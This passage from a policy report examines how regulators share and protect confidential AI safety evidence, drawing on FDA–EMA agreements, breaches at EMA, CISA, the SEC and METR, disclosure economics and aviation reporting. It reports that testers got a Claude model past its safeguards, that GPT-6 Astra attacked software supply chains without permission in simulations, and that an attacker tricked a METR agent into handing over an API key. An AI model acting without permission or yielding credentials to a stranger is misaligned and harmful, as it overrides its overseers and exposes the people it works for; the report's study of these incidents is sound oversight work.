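The exception covered manufacturing secrets only if the company gave written permission, apart from a narrow allowance for foreign scientists working at FDA. From 2003 the European authorities sent FDA complete reports on their factory inspections, but FDA removed trade secrets from the reports it sent in return, according to FDAnews' *FDA, EMA Agree to Expanded Sharing of Inspection Information* (2017). Schwartz (2017) points out in *Another Brick in the Wall* that the redacted reports gave European regulators little help in deciding whether to act against an American factory.

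In July 2012, Congress allowed FDA to share trade secrets from an inspection with a foreign government that could obtain them itself and will use them only for civil regulation. FDA may also share other trade secrets when it has reason to think a drug will probably cause serious harm or death. In both cases, FDA's commissioner must first certify that the foreign government has the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets. FDA took five years to certify EMA and the Commission's health department, and signed a new commitment with them in August 2017.

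FDA promised not to disclose European information without permission from its owner or a statement from the European side that it was no longer secret. The Europeans couldn't promise as much, because EU access law binds them. In the text published by FDA, they promise to protect American information "if and insofar as" an exception in the access regulation covers it, and to rely on those exceptions in good faith when someone requests it. One exception protects international relations, and a public interest in disclosure can't override it, so a document supplied by FDA may be better protected from disclosure by EMA than one supplied by a drug company.

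Each side also promised to tell the other if a court or legislature demanded the information, although the Europeans would do so only if it didn't harm the inquiry. Neither text creates legal obligations. If one side leaked the other's documents, the main penalty would be losing access to future ones.

The benefits are measurable, at least in inspectors' time. Under a related agreement, in force since November 2017, the US and the EU can rely on each other's factory inspections. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019) reports that FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU by December 2019 after reading European reports. An industry note, *MRA*, quotes FDA as saying that this reliance let it cut routine inspections in the EU by 25% in 2019. In the year to September 2025, FDA recognised 368 routine inspections of drug factories in the EU by foreign authorities and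 carried out 199 inspections of its own there, according to its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. The 199 include inspections of medical-device factories, which the agreement doesn't cover.

To get these savings, FDA staff had to observe audits of all 28 national inspectorates, which took from 2014 to July 2019. The figures don't show whether medicines became safer. A National Academies committee that FDA asked to study such agreements around the world found surprisingly little data on how well they worked.

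### Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act

Article 78(5) lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU, but doesn't require them to. The exchange must be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements, and the EU side must already have a confidentiality arrangement with the recipient that guarantees adequate protection. The paragraph doesn't require the developer's consent, so the Commission could share a developer's Model Report without asking.

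No one seems to have made such an arrangement for AI evidence yet. The 2017 commitments on medicines would be an obvious model, but the word "regulatory" may exclude the American and British institutes, which test models but do not regulate the companies that make them. The Commission could read the word broadly, but a developer that objected would have a reasonable argument. New York's new AI office fits the wording better, although it is a state office rather than a national one.

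A Model Report sent to the US government would also become subject to American freedom-of-information law. Exemption 4 would probably protect most of it, since the developer keeps it private. But the American testing centre doesn't seem to have a rule like FDA's that expressly protects business information supplied by foreign authorities.

### The US and UK agreement of 2024

The United States and Britain began sharing without any such statute. In April 2024 their AI safety institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, model access and staff, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

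The two institutes published their first joint test, a pre-release evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024. The model completed 90% of the cybersecurity tasks set below expert level and 36% of those set at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. It did worse than human experts on biology questions, except in some cases where it had specialist software. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. A joint report on OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December.

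Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to the testing, so the institutes did not share models across borders without the developers' consent. The institutes pooled methods and results and published scores, but did not publish the prompts that defeated the safeguards. There is no public sign that either institute gave the other a developer's internal risk assessment or incident records. These would be harder to share than test results because the developer, not the institutes, wrote them.

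Since then the published joint work has moved to Chinese models. AISI's list of publications shows no joint report with the Americans on a US company's model after o1, and their joint report of July 2026 was on Moonshot's Kimi K3. They may share more in private. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI's findings inform its work with international counterparts, companies and national security partners, but not which findings or on what terms.

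Model access is the most valuable thing the 2024 agreement covers, and it no longer depends only on the developer's goodwill. News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump told Anthropic in June 2026 to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. The following week, leaders at the G7 summit in France discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access. By late July AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the order did not block its access for long, if at all.

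### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It now has ten members, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

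The network mostly shares methods. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, members worked on how to test AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. They completed their first guide to best practice in July 2026. Common methods reduce duplicated work without sending confidential information abroad, and they help one country interpret another's test scores. They do little for early warning, which requires countries to share findings about particular models quickly.

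Ten members would find it difficult to exchange confidential files as a group, because a shared document would be only as safe as the weakest member's laws allowed. Smaller agreements are easier to negotiate. Britain signed one with Australia's institute in May 2026 to share research findings and work together on testing practice, and issued a joint statement with Germany in June.

### Alerts under the Paris Call

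On 9 November 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* quotes the signatories' promise of "early warning systems" for "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and also names Japan as a supporter.

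ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the signatories will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. They agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. The declaration isn't binding, and press accounts don't explain who would receive an alert or how recipients would keep it confidential. Britain and the United States attended the meeting but are not on BetaKit's list of signatories.

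The alerts would help some governments much more than others. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice must already report serious incidents to the AI Office, and California also requires incident reports. Canada relies mainly on voluntary commitments, so a warning from the AI Office might tell Canadian officials something they would not otherwise learn. If the warning contained confidential information, the AI Office would need an arrangement with Canada under Article 78(5). Canada could offer a good one, because its access law normally obliges officials to refuse requests for information that a foreign government supplied in confidence. A warning from California would be harder to arrange, since SB 53 does not list foreign governments among those with whom the state may share incident reports.

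Keeping alerts short could avoid much of this. The recipient needs to know which model failed, what it did and what to switch off, but usually does not need the developer's full account of the cause.

### AISI's published results

Published evidence is available to every government at once, without a confidentiality agreement. AISI published its first results in May 2024 but identified the five models it had tested only by colours such as red and purple, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). Since November 2024, it has named the models in its main evaluations.

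On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, had taken control of the target in Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in all 12 attempts. AISI had tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the median run cost $168, but that AISI had spent five months building the network. A government would save far more by borrowing a test like this one than by borrowing its result.

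AISI disclosed the weaknesses of its own test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, provided no human defenders, and mistakenly configured a router in a way that gave the models a better starting position than it had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice to organisations alongside the results. It could hardly have explained that advice if only a few officials in Washington had received the findings.

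No public document seems to set out who makes the final decision about what AISI publishes on a developer's model. Testing is voluntary, so a developer that disliked the terms could refuse access to its next model. AISI published its reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-6.2 Astra after the developers had released the models, which spared the companies an awkward disclosure before launch. But AISI also publishes unflattering findings. In September 2026 it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

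Readers can't tell whether the developers have no veto over bad news or have one and choose not to use it. They also can't tell what AISI left out. It would take AISI little effort to publish the standard terms of its testing agreements, as METR does when it describes what a company could remove from its reports.

### What an institute without legal powers can promise

AISI can promise a developer that its staff will keep a secret, and the courts can enforce a genuine duty of confidence. But AISI can't promise that a document will never become public, because Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to its parent department. The promise still helps, since the act exempts information supplied in confidence. The act also exempts confidential information from another state, but for that exemption officials must weigh the public interest in releasing the information. Similarly, EMA promises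 FDA only as much secrecy as EU access law allows, even though it has a regulator's powers.

The American testing centre would find it harder to send secrets abroad. A regulation and a statute authorise the FDA to do so, but the centre seems to have neither, so staff who gave a developer's trade secrets to London without permission might be breaking the Trade Secrets Act. The government's framework for testing new models might cover sharing among allies, but officials have withheld all seven pages.

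The safest course is to ask developers for permission when they submit the evidence. An agreement could name the institutes that may read the evidence, say what they may use it for, and separate test results from the developer's own documents. Developers might well accept this, because supporting one set of tests takes less of their engineers' time than supporting several.

Neither institute can compel anyone to share. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in July that AISI receives early access to the latest main models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI has to persuade any company that declines. Its 2024 agreement with the Americans is a memorandum of understanding, which normally creates no legal duties, so AISI probably couldn't insist on seeing an American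 result either.

Legal powers over companies would give an authority more to share, but they wouldn't solve that second problem, since even FDA shares trade secrets with Europe only at its own discretion. The AI Office can now demand documents and access to models, but Article 78(5) limits what it may pass on. The American and British institutes can work together much more informally, but only on what developers choose to give them. Narayan has not ruled out legislation on testing before release. If Britain makes testing compulsory, the same act could authorise AISI to send evidence abroad and protect what it receives in return, as American law already does for FDA.

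## Leaks and thefts of confidential submissions

Confidentiality rules bind officials and their advisers but don't stop hackers. They have broken into systems where a drug regulator, a cybersecurity agency and a financial regulator kept companies' confidential filings. When a testing institute sends a developer's evidence to an ally, it creates another copy that could be stolen. No AI authority seems to have disclosed a theft of developers' evidence, but METR, the nonprofit that reviews AI companies' risk reports, had two security incidents in 2026.

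### Vaccine files at the European Medicines Agency

In December 2020, while EMA was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines, it announced that someone had broken into its systems. DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020) reports that the hackers used a staff member's account, got past the second step of the login, and were detected because they logged in at unusual times. EMA's director, Emer Cooke, said they had had access for a couple of weeks, according to SecurityWeek. But the newspaper De Volkskrant later reported that Russian hackers had had access for over a month and that Chinese hackers had got in earlier that year, according to Gizmodo.

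RAPS (2021) reports that Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna acknowledged that hackers had accessed documents from their vaccine submissions to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). EMA said the breach affected a single IT application, and that the hackers had also read confidential emails from November 2020 about its evaluation of the vaccines.

In January 2021 some of the material appeared online. EMA explained that the individual emails were genuine, but that the thieves had selected and combined messages from different people, taken screenshots from several mailboxes and added their own titles. It thought the altered material could undermine trust in vaccines. Secrecy makes this kind of harm to the public harder to repair, because readers who can't see the original correspondence have to rely on the regulator's account of it. EMA could at least point to its published assessments of the two vaccines.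 The American AI testing centre has published so few of its results that it would have little public evidence with which to rebut a doctored leak.

The harm to the companies is harder to judge. EMA later published the clinical reports on the same vaccines, so any trial results among the stolen files would soon have been public anyway. Losing manufacturing details would have been more serious. The security researcher Mikko Hyppönen (2020) pointed out that BioNTech could protect its research on its own systems but not once the regulator had it.

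EMA strengthened its security, and its insurer reimbursed everything it had spent because of the attack. The European Court of Auditors' *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2022) found that at least 22 EU bodies had suffered significant incidents in two years. Only 38 of the 65 bodies surveyed had an IT security strategy or plan that senior management had approved. Even at the Commission, which now houses the AI Office, only five departments were using the tool for checking compliance with its security rules. The EU has since adopted binding security rules for its institutions, so security may have improved.

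### Security plans for American chemical plants

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a programme to keep terrorists away from dangerous chemicals. Plants told the agency which chemicals they held, and plants it considered high-risk also had to submit an assessment of their weaknesses and a plan for fixing them. All of this went into one online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool.

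CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports that on 23 January 2024 an intruder got into a device that handled remote connections to the system. The intruder installed a web shell, a program for running commands on a machine remotely, and returned to it several times over two days. CISA noticed the intrusion on 26 January and took the system offline. It found no evidence that the intruder had gone beyond the device or copied anything. The files were encrypted, and the intruder's type of access did not reach the keys.

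This was a good outcome, given how dangerous the collection was. The plants' files could include the location of security features, the types of barrier and alarm, and how the plant stored and shipped its chemicals. They are the closest equivalent to an AI developer's tests of its own safeguards, since an attacker could use either to find where the protection is weak. Anyone who copied the whole system would have had this information for every high-risk plant in the programme.

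CISA detected the intrusion in three days but took almost five months to warn the plants, in letters dated 20 June 2024 (CISA 2024). The system also held personal details of people whom plants had submitted for terrorist vetting between December 2015 and July 2023. CISA had no authority to collect their addresses, so it could not warn them directly and had to ask the plants to do so.

The programme's legal authority also lapsed in July 2023. Six months later, the programme was no longer running, but the system still held its files.

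### Unpublished earnings at the Securities and Exchange Commission

American companies file their financial reports through EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system. They can send a test filing first to check that the system will accept it. Some companies put their real, unpublished earnings into these tests, although the SEC hadn't asked them to.

In 2016 a hacker used a flaw in the SEC's test-filing software to bypass the login and copy files. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the hackers took thousands of test filings, including 157 earnings announcements. SEC (2019) alleges that from May to October 2016, traders traded on the results before the companies published them and made at least $4.1 million. The investors on the other side of those trades got worse prices. The SEC says the same hacker had earlier broken into newswire services, which also receive earnings announcements before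 the public does.

The SEC's technical staff found the flaw in 2016, fixed it and reported it to the Department of Homeland Security, but apparently didn't work out what hackers had accessed through it. In *Testimony on “Examining the SEC’s Agenda, Operations, and Budget”*, Clayton (2017) told Congress that he had learned of the intrusion only in August 2017, from an enforcement investigation, three months after becoming the SEC's chairman. Another commissioner had also only just heard about it, according to ThinkAdvisor (2017). Within a week, Clayton had to correct his statement that the hackers didn't seem to have obtained personal data, because staff had found a stolen file containing two people's names, dates of birth and social security numbers.

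The SEC charged nine people and companies in January 2019. Two of the traders charged, and a company that one of them controlled, settled in November 2020, according to the SEC's *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020).

Traders would also pay for some AI safety evidence. If a publicly traded developer's next model did badly in a government's safety tests, anyone who knew before the announcement could bet against the company's shares.

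### METR's rules and its two incidents

METR has published the rules it used as of February 2026 to protect AI companies' confidential information. The rules sort information into six levels, from public to accessible to only a few people. Staff refer to an unreleased model only by an animal codename, even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and only the researchers evaluating the model can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions.

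The rules also list easy mistakes, such as letting a calendar entry appear on the screen outside a meeting room, or betting on a prediction market about something staff know from work. Even saying that METR *doesn't* have access to a model reveals information, because a listener can work out by elimination which models it does have access to. METR logs and reviews slips and near-misses.

The first incident began the following month, outside the systems that the rules protect best. METR (2026) explains that a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page in an app written with AI. A flaw in the app silently switched the login off. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for the key to METR's account with a model developer. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR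 for free.

METR routinely runs very large tests, so heavy use didn't look suspicious, and the free account had no spending limit. The key worked only with public models, and the researcher had no access to confidential material, so the separation between sensitive and ordinary work protected it.

In May, after a tip-off, METR saw attackers probing its public systems, guessing at logins and trying to trick staff, using AI agents for much of the work. During the same period, METR had accidentally left an internal database open to queries through its public website. The database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but someone had mistakenly loaded data from sensitive models into it. METR took the website feature down when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward.

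METR believes that nobody took sensitive data in either incident. The attackers touched the faulty feature in passing, but there was no evidence that they discovered how to exploit it. METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public websites onto separate infrastructure. Before publishing its account, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes.

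The misplaced data matter more for regulators than the stolen key does. Three ordinary mistakes (a file in the wrong place, a flawed website feature, and restoring that feature without checking it) came close to exposing confidential material without any skilled attack. Officials can also release things by mistake. According to Capricor, FDA did so when it included a passage in a public rejection letter in error. To guard against one such mistake, the SEC now requires investment funds to state whether each report is public or confidential, and its system rejects a report if the answer doesn't match the type of form.

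### Collecting less, and collecting it later

The SEC's response to the EDGAR theft is the best model for an authority deciding how much confidential information to hold. When the theft became public, the SEC was about to start collecting detailed monthly reports, most of them confidential, on what investment funds owned. The funds' trade association asked for a delay and warned that a breach would cause "irreparable harm", according to Dechert's *SEC Announces Delay in Form N-PORT Filing Requirements* (2017).

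The SEC delayed the reports and reconsidered what it needed. SEC's *Amendments to the Timing Requirements for Filing Reports on Form N-Port* (2019) sets out what it did to shrink the store of secrets:

- It had already stopped requiring social security numbers and some other personal details on certain forms.
- It let funds file the monthly reports up to 60 days after the end of each quarter, instead of 30 days after each month. By then the information was stale and worth much less to a thief. The SEC could also publish most of the last report of the quarter on arrival, instead of guarding it for a month.
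- It required funds to have each month's data ready in their own records within 30 days, and to hand it over promptly on request.

The public could still read the same data on the same schedule, but the SEC's own staff would normally see it later. The delay was evidently a real drawback, because in 2024 the SEC voted to go back to monthly filing, though it later postponed the change.

Delaying disclosure protects secrets that lose their value quickly, such as earnings or a model's release date. It gives little protection to a description of a plant's weak fence or a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, because these stay dangerous until someone fixes the weakness. An authority that needs such material should delete it once it no longer needs it, as Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires, or leave it with the company.

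By contrast, signatories to the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office their full Model Reports, including how they protect their models from theft. A single break-in could therefore expose the defences of most leading Western developers, much as one at the chemical tool could have exposed those of the plants. The AI Office needs to know whether the developers' defences are adequate, but it could judge this by reading the details at each developer's offices and keeping only its conclusion.

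In California and New York, developers keep the unredacted documents, but officials have no stated right to see them. A state could leave the documents with developers and still read them on request, as the SEC's rule for funds allows.

Collecting less also reduces public access, because journalists could not request reports that the AI Office had left with developers. The authority should therefore hold the scores, the developer's argument that the risk is acceptable, and the basic facts of any incident. The public has the strongest claim to read these parts, and a thief would gain the least from them.

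### Inspection on the developer's premises

If an inspector reads evidence on the developer's own computers and takes away only notes, there is no second copy to steal. The AI Act already requires documentation to stay on site when police or border authorities build their own high-risk systems. METR's team inside Anthropic will work on Anthropic's laptops, so more of what the team reads should stay on Anthropic's systems than when Anthropic sent documents to METR.

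Developers' own systems can also be hacked. As Clayton (2019) wrote in *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action*, "No system can be entirely safe from a cyber intrusion." But thieves can already attack the developer, and inspection avoids giving them a second target with possibly weaker defences.

Reading evidence on site makes an inspector's work harder. The developer can see which files she opens and guess what worries her. She can't compare two companies' reports side by side, or show a puzzling table to a statistician the following week. She may also be unable to return to the evidence years later. The Cochrane team could re-examine old Tamiflu trials partly because the European Medicines Agency held copies of the reports.

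The developer might also change a document after the visit. A simple safeguard is for the developer to file a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document, when the inspector reads it. Changing even one word of the document would change the code. A thief could learn nothing useful about the contents from the hash, so the authority could store it anywhere. This safeguard would work only if the law also made developers keep the documents, as California's and New York's laws already do for their public reports.

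Inspection suits scheduled reviews better than emergencies. If a model has helped someone attack a hospital, officials need a written report within hours and do not have time to schedule an inspection.

Outside researchers could read safety evidence in a reading room, similar to one the pesticide industry proposed in 1981. Manufacturers wanted safety data to go into a public "reading room", where they could supply summaries in place of raw data they wanted to keep confidential. *Disclosure of Pesticide Safety Data* (Safir and Davis, 1982) describes how unions, environmental groups and EPA opposed the plan until its backers dropped it. EPA's deputy administrator warned that limiting people to summaries could destroy public confidence in the agency's decisions. Critics also asked who would screen the readers, and on what conditions.

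Most of those objections were to the summaries. A reading room where researchers chosen by the regulator could read the full text would address them. It would suit evidence such as the measurements that Anthropic removed from METR's November study, because no one needs to take a copy away.

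## Does publication make companies less candid?

A reading room protects evidence from theft, but an older argument for secrecy is that companies will give worse evidence to a regulator that publishes it than to one that keeps it secret. The European Commission used this argument when it refused access to X's risk report, and American judges relied on it in 1992 to protect reports that nuclear operators had submitted voluntarily. The argument also depends on this loss outweighing what outsiders gain by reading the evidence, so someone could accept that publication makes evidence worse and still favour it.

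Companies could become less candid by submitting less, writing the same documents more vaguely, or avoiding tests whose results they wouldn't want the public to read.

A legal duty to submit evidence mostly stops companies from submitting less, because officials can see whether a report has arrived, but it does little to prevent vague writing. An engineer who would have written "we don't know why the model did this" can instead write that the behaviour is under investigation, and either sentence satisfies the law. Demanding raw material helps a little, because nobody can soften a transcript by rewording it. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, asks for randomly chosen samples from each test.

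A company also can't submit the result of a test it never ran, and a regulator can order only the tests it thinks of. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives two American examples. Bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test whether a mattress resisted a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke was poisonous. Regulators know much less about which tests an AI model needs, so developers have more choice over what they find out.

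### How buyers interpret silence

In theory, a company with something to hide shouldn't gain much by keeping quiet. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because anyone can count the apples later. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer assumes exactly six. The seller therefore does best by giving the exact number, even if no law requires it. Paul Milgrom reached much the same conclusion in the same year.

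If readers assume the worst about every blacked-out paragraph, companies have reason to black out only what they must. In practice, companies keep quiet much more often than this would suggest, as FDA officials found when they compared rejection letters with press releases.

One explanation is that people are too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had volunteers play a simple disclosure game. Players with private information revealed it when it was good and withheld it when it was bad. Many of the players who had to guess the information weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Few members of the public get that kind of feedback with safety reports.

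The other explanation matters more for candour. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. If some sellers haven't counted, buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has bad news or doesn't know the number, so a seller with bad news can conceal it by staying silent.

### Why a duty to publish can discourage testing

An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism Polinsky and Shavell worked out. Suppose 100 companies each sell a different product, worth $100 to a customer minus any harm it does. Half of the products are harmless and half do $40 of harm, but nobody can tell which are which without a test. Forty of the companies can run the test for $8 per customer, and for the other 60 it is far too expensive.

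If companies may keep their results private, the 40 companies run the test. Twenty find that their product is harmless, announce it and charge $100. The other 20 find that theirs is harmful and say nothing. Customers then see 80 silent companies, of which 60 never tested and 20 found harm. The average harm among the 80 is $25, so customers will pay $75. A harmful product, worth $60, sells for $15 too much.

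If companies must publish their results, customers know that a company that publishes nothing hasn't tested. They assume the overall average harm of $20 and pay $80. A company that tests has an even chance of being paid $100 or $60, which also averages $80, but the test costs $8, so none of the 40 companies runs it.

The table shows what a company with the $8 test can expect to earn per customer.

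| Rule | If it doesn't test | If it tests |
|---|---|---|
| It may keep results private | $75 | $79.50 |
| It must publish results | $80 | $72 |
| It may keep results private, but a regulator reads them and bans harmful products | $80 | $42 |

The last row, an addition to the economists' argument, applies directly to confidential filing. The company's results stay secret, but it has even less reason to test than under a duty to publish, because a bad result would lose it the whole market. Secrecy encourages testing only if whoever receives the results won't do the company much harm. But a regulator must be able to act on bad results to be of much use, so it can't give companies all the reassurance that the theory requires.

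In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, a test still has some value to a company that must publish the result, because the company can adjust its price to what it has learned, but the value is always lower than when the company can stay silent. They show that either rule can be better for society. Customers learn which products companies have found to be bad if publication is required, but voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and so to more good news.

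They also identify two situations in which the conflict disappears. If the government could perfectly control how much companies test, it should require them to publish the results. And if companies had to compensate everyone their products harmed, whether or not they had been careless, customers would have no reason to consider the results when deciding what to buy. Current AI law is not close to either situation.

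A duty to publish also works only if the state can find out that a company ran a test. The European Food Safety Authority learns of pesticide studies because companies must notify it when they commission them. But this rule gives companies a reason not to commission optional studies. This does less harm for pesticides than it would for AI, because the law already requires most of the important pesticide studies.

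Economists disagree about whether less testing would be bad. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers who may stay silent investigate too much, and that society does better by making them disclose. A test that only helps a seller get a better price is largely a waste of money, but a safety test can be worthwhile when someone can use the result to fix the product.

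Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that Shavell's conclusion depends on the seller initially knowing no more than the buyer. In their example, a homeowner already suspects that there is water under the foundations. A survey could confirm this, and whoever owned the house could then repair it. If the law makes owners disclose survey results, owners of sound houses pay for surveys they don't need to distinguish themselves from owners of damaged ones. Owners who suspect water avoid surveys, so that buyers will assume their houses are sound but were never surveyed. This avoidance is the problem to worry about with AI, because a developer that already suspects its model has a dangerous ability has the most reason not to test for it.

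Bar-Gill and Porat also examine a compromise in which the seller must disclose only after the sale. Sellers then investigate more than if they had to disclose beforehand, and buyers still get the information they need for repairs. The European Medicines Agency similarly publishes trial reports after its decision. A drug company knows that bad results will become public, but those results can't put off customers before the drug has a licence.

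### Danish pilots and air traffic controllers

The clearest figures on candour come from Danish aviation, where secrecy rules changed twice in four years, in opposite directions. Airlines and the aviation authority had long used pilots' reports of things that went wrong. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003) notes that nothing protected pilots from prosecution or stopped the press from obtaining the reports.

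In 1997 the authority had to disclose the contents of reports under the freedom-of-information law. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), written by a director of the authority, reports that airlines and other operators criticized it, that the accident investigators stopped sending it additional information, and that it received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

This is the best evidence that publicity alone reduces reporting, because Christensen mentions no change in the rules on punishment at the time. But it is only a fraction on a slide, without the totals or any account of what else happened in those two years. Pilots may also have feared publicity partly because a published report could reach a prosecutor.

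The reversal came after the chairman of the air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television in 2000 why controllers didn't report mistakes. Parliament unanimously passed a new law in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) sets out its main terms:

- Staff must report incidents, and can be fined if they don't.
- Nobody may punish a person for an incident that he or she reports within 72 hours, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence, or drink or drugs.
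- The reports are exempt from the freedom-of-information law, and an official who breaks the guarantee of confidentiality commits an offence.

The immunity gives people a strong reason to report before someone else does. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller has immunity only after reporting it too.

Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the year after, according to GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists. That comparison overstates the change, because the new total includes many minor events that controllers had not been reporting before. Reports of losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, give a fairer comparison. They rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, or about threefold. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and continued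 to receive about 3,700 a year until at least early 2007.

Denmark introduced secrecy, immunity and a duty to report together, so these figures can't show which of them mattered most. The air traffic service also made reporting easier, with electronic forms and regular feedback to staff. When it briefed controllers on the new system, they raised concerns about both confidentiality and punishment.

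A Dutch case suggests that fear of punishment makes people less candid. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, and the judges found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Reports from controllers then fell by half, according to the aviation journalist Moxon. The prosecution was enough to cause this drop without any policy of publishing the reports, although a trial is also a kind of publicity.

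Generalising from experiences like these, Dekker and Laursen find that reporting systems receive far more reports after becoming confidential, and that reports can almost stop when courts threaten to expose the people who wrote them. They attribute the drop to fear of retribution from bosses or authorities, not to people's dislike of having their reports read.

The Danish public still gets an anonymised summary from the authority every year, and since 2004 the authority has added analysis and an account of its response. Reports also led to a campaign in 2002 against runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle strays onto a runway. The number involving private pilots fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. The overall flow of reports held up, which suggests that pilots had not simply stopped reporting incursions.

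The United States goes further and lets outsiders read the reports themselves. Christensen traces the American system to a 1974 crash near Washington that killed 92 people. Pilots, controllers and others send their accounts to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database. The Federal Aviation Administration waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days. People have filed well over a million reports since 1976. The system has worked this way since its early days, so there is no earlier secret period to compare it with. But it shows that a system can publish the text of reports and still receive a great many, as long as readers can't identify the people who file them and those people have something to gain.

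### Surgeons' published death rates

Publication can also change the evidence even when everyone reports honestly. In December 1990 New York began publishing the death rates of each hospital's heart bypass patients, and in 1992 it added each surgeon's. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see things about a patient that the statisticians couldn't.

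*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared New York and Pennsylvania with the rest of the country, using records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. It measured illness by patients' hospital stays and hospital spending in the previous year. After publication began, the illness of bypass patients in the two states fell by 4% to 5% relative to other states. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away, showed no such fall. The number of bypass operations rose, but only among healthier patients.

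Sicker patients did worse. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from 9.4%, and second heart attacks rose by half a point. The effect on deaths was less clear because it was statistically significant under only one of the two start dates the researchers tried for New York. These results fit a survey, cited by Dranove and colleagues, in which 63% of heart surgeons admitted to accepting only healthier candidates because of the published figures.

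One benefit was that sicker patients became more likely to end up in teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. Earlier studies found that New York's figures led to large improvements in care, but those studies included only patients who had the operation, so they would have missed those whom surgeons turned away. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the figures did harm on balance, at least in the short run.

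The surgeons could not withhold their results or make them vague, so they chose cases that would improve them. An AI developer could do the same by choosing a hazard test that its model will pass, or by testing with less persistent attackers. Keeping the scores private would remove only some of the temptation, because a hospital manager or regulator who used secret death rates to decide which surgeons to keep would give them much the same reason to avoid very sick patients. A better defence is to have someone other than the developer choose the tests.

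### Audit firms and drug companies

The pilots and surgeons were mostly protecting their own careers. A company has more reasons to fear publication, including lawsuits and the reactions of customers and shareholders, but it also has a harder time staying silent, because many employees know what is in its files.

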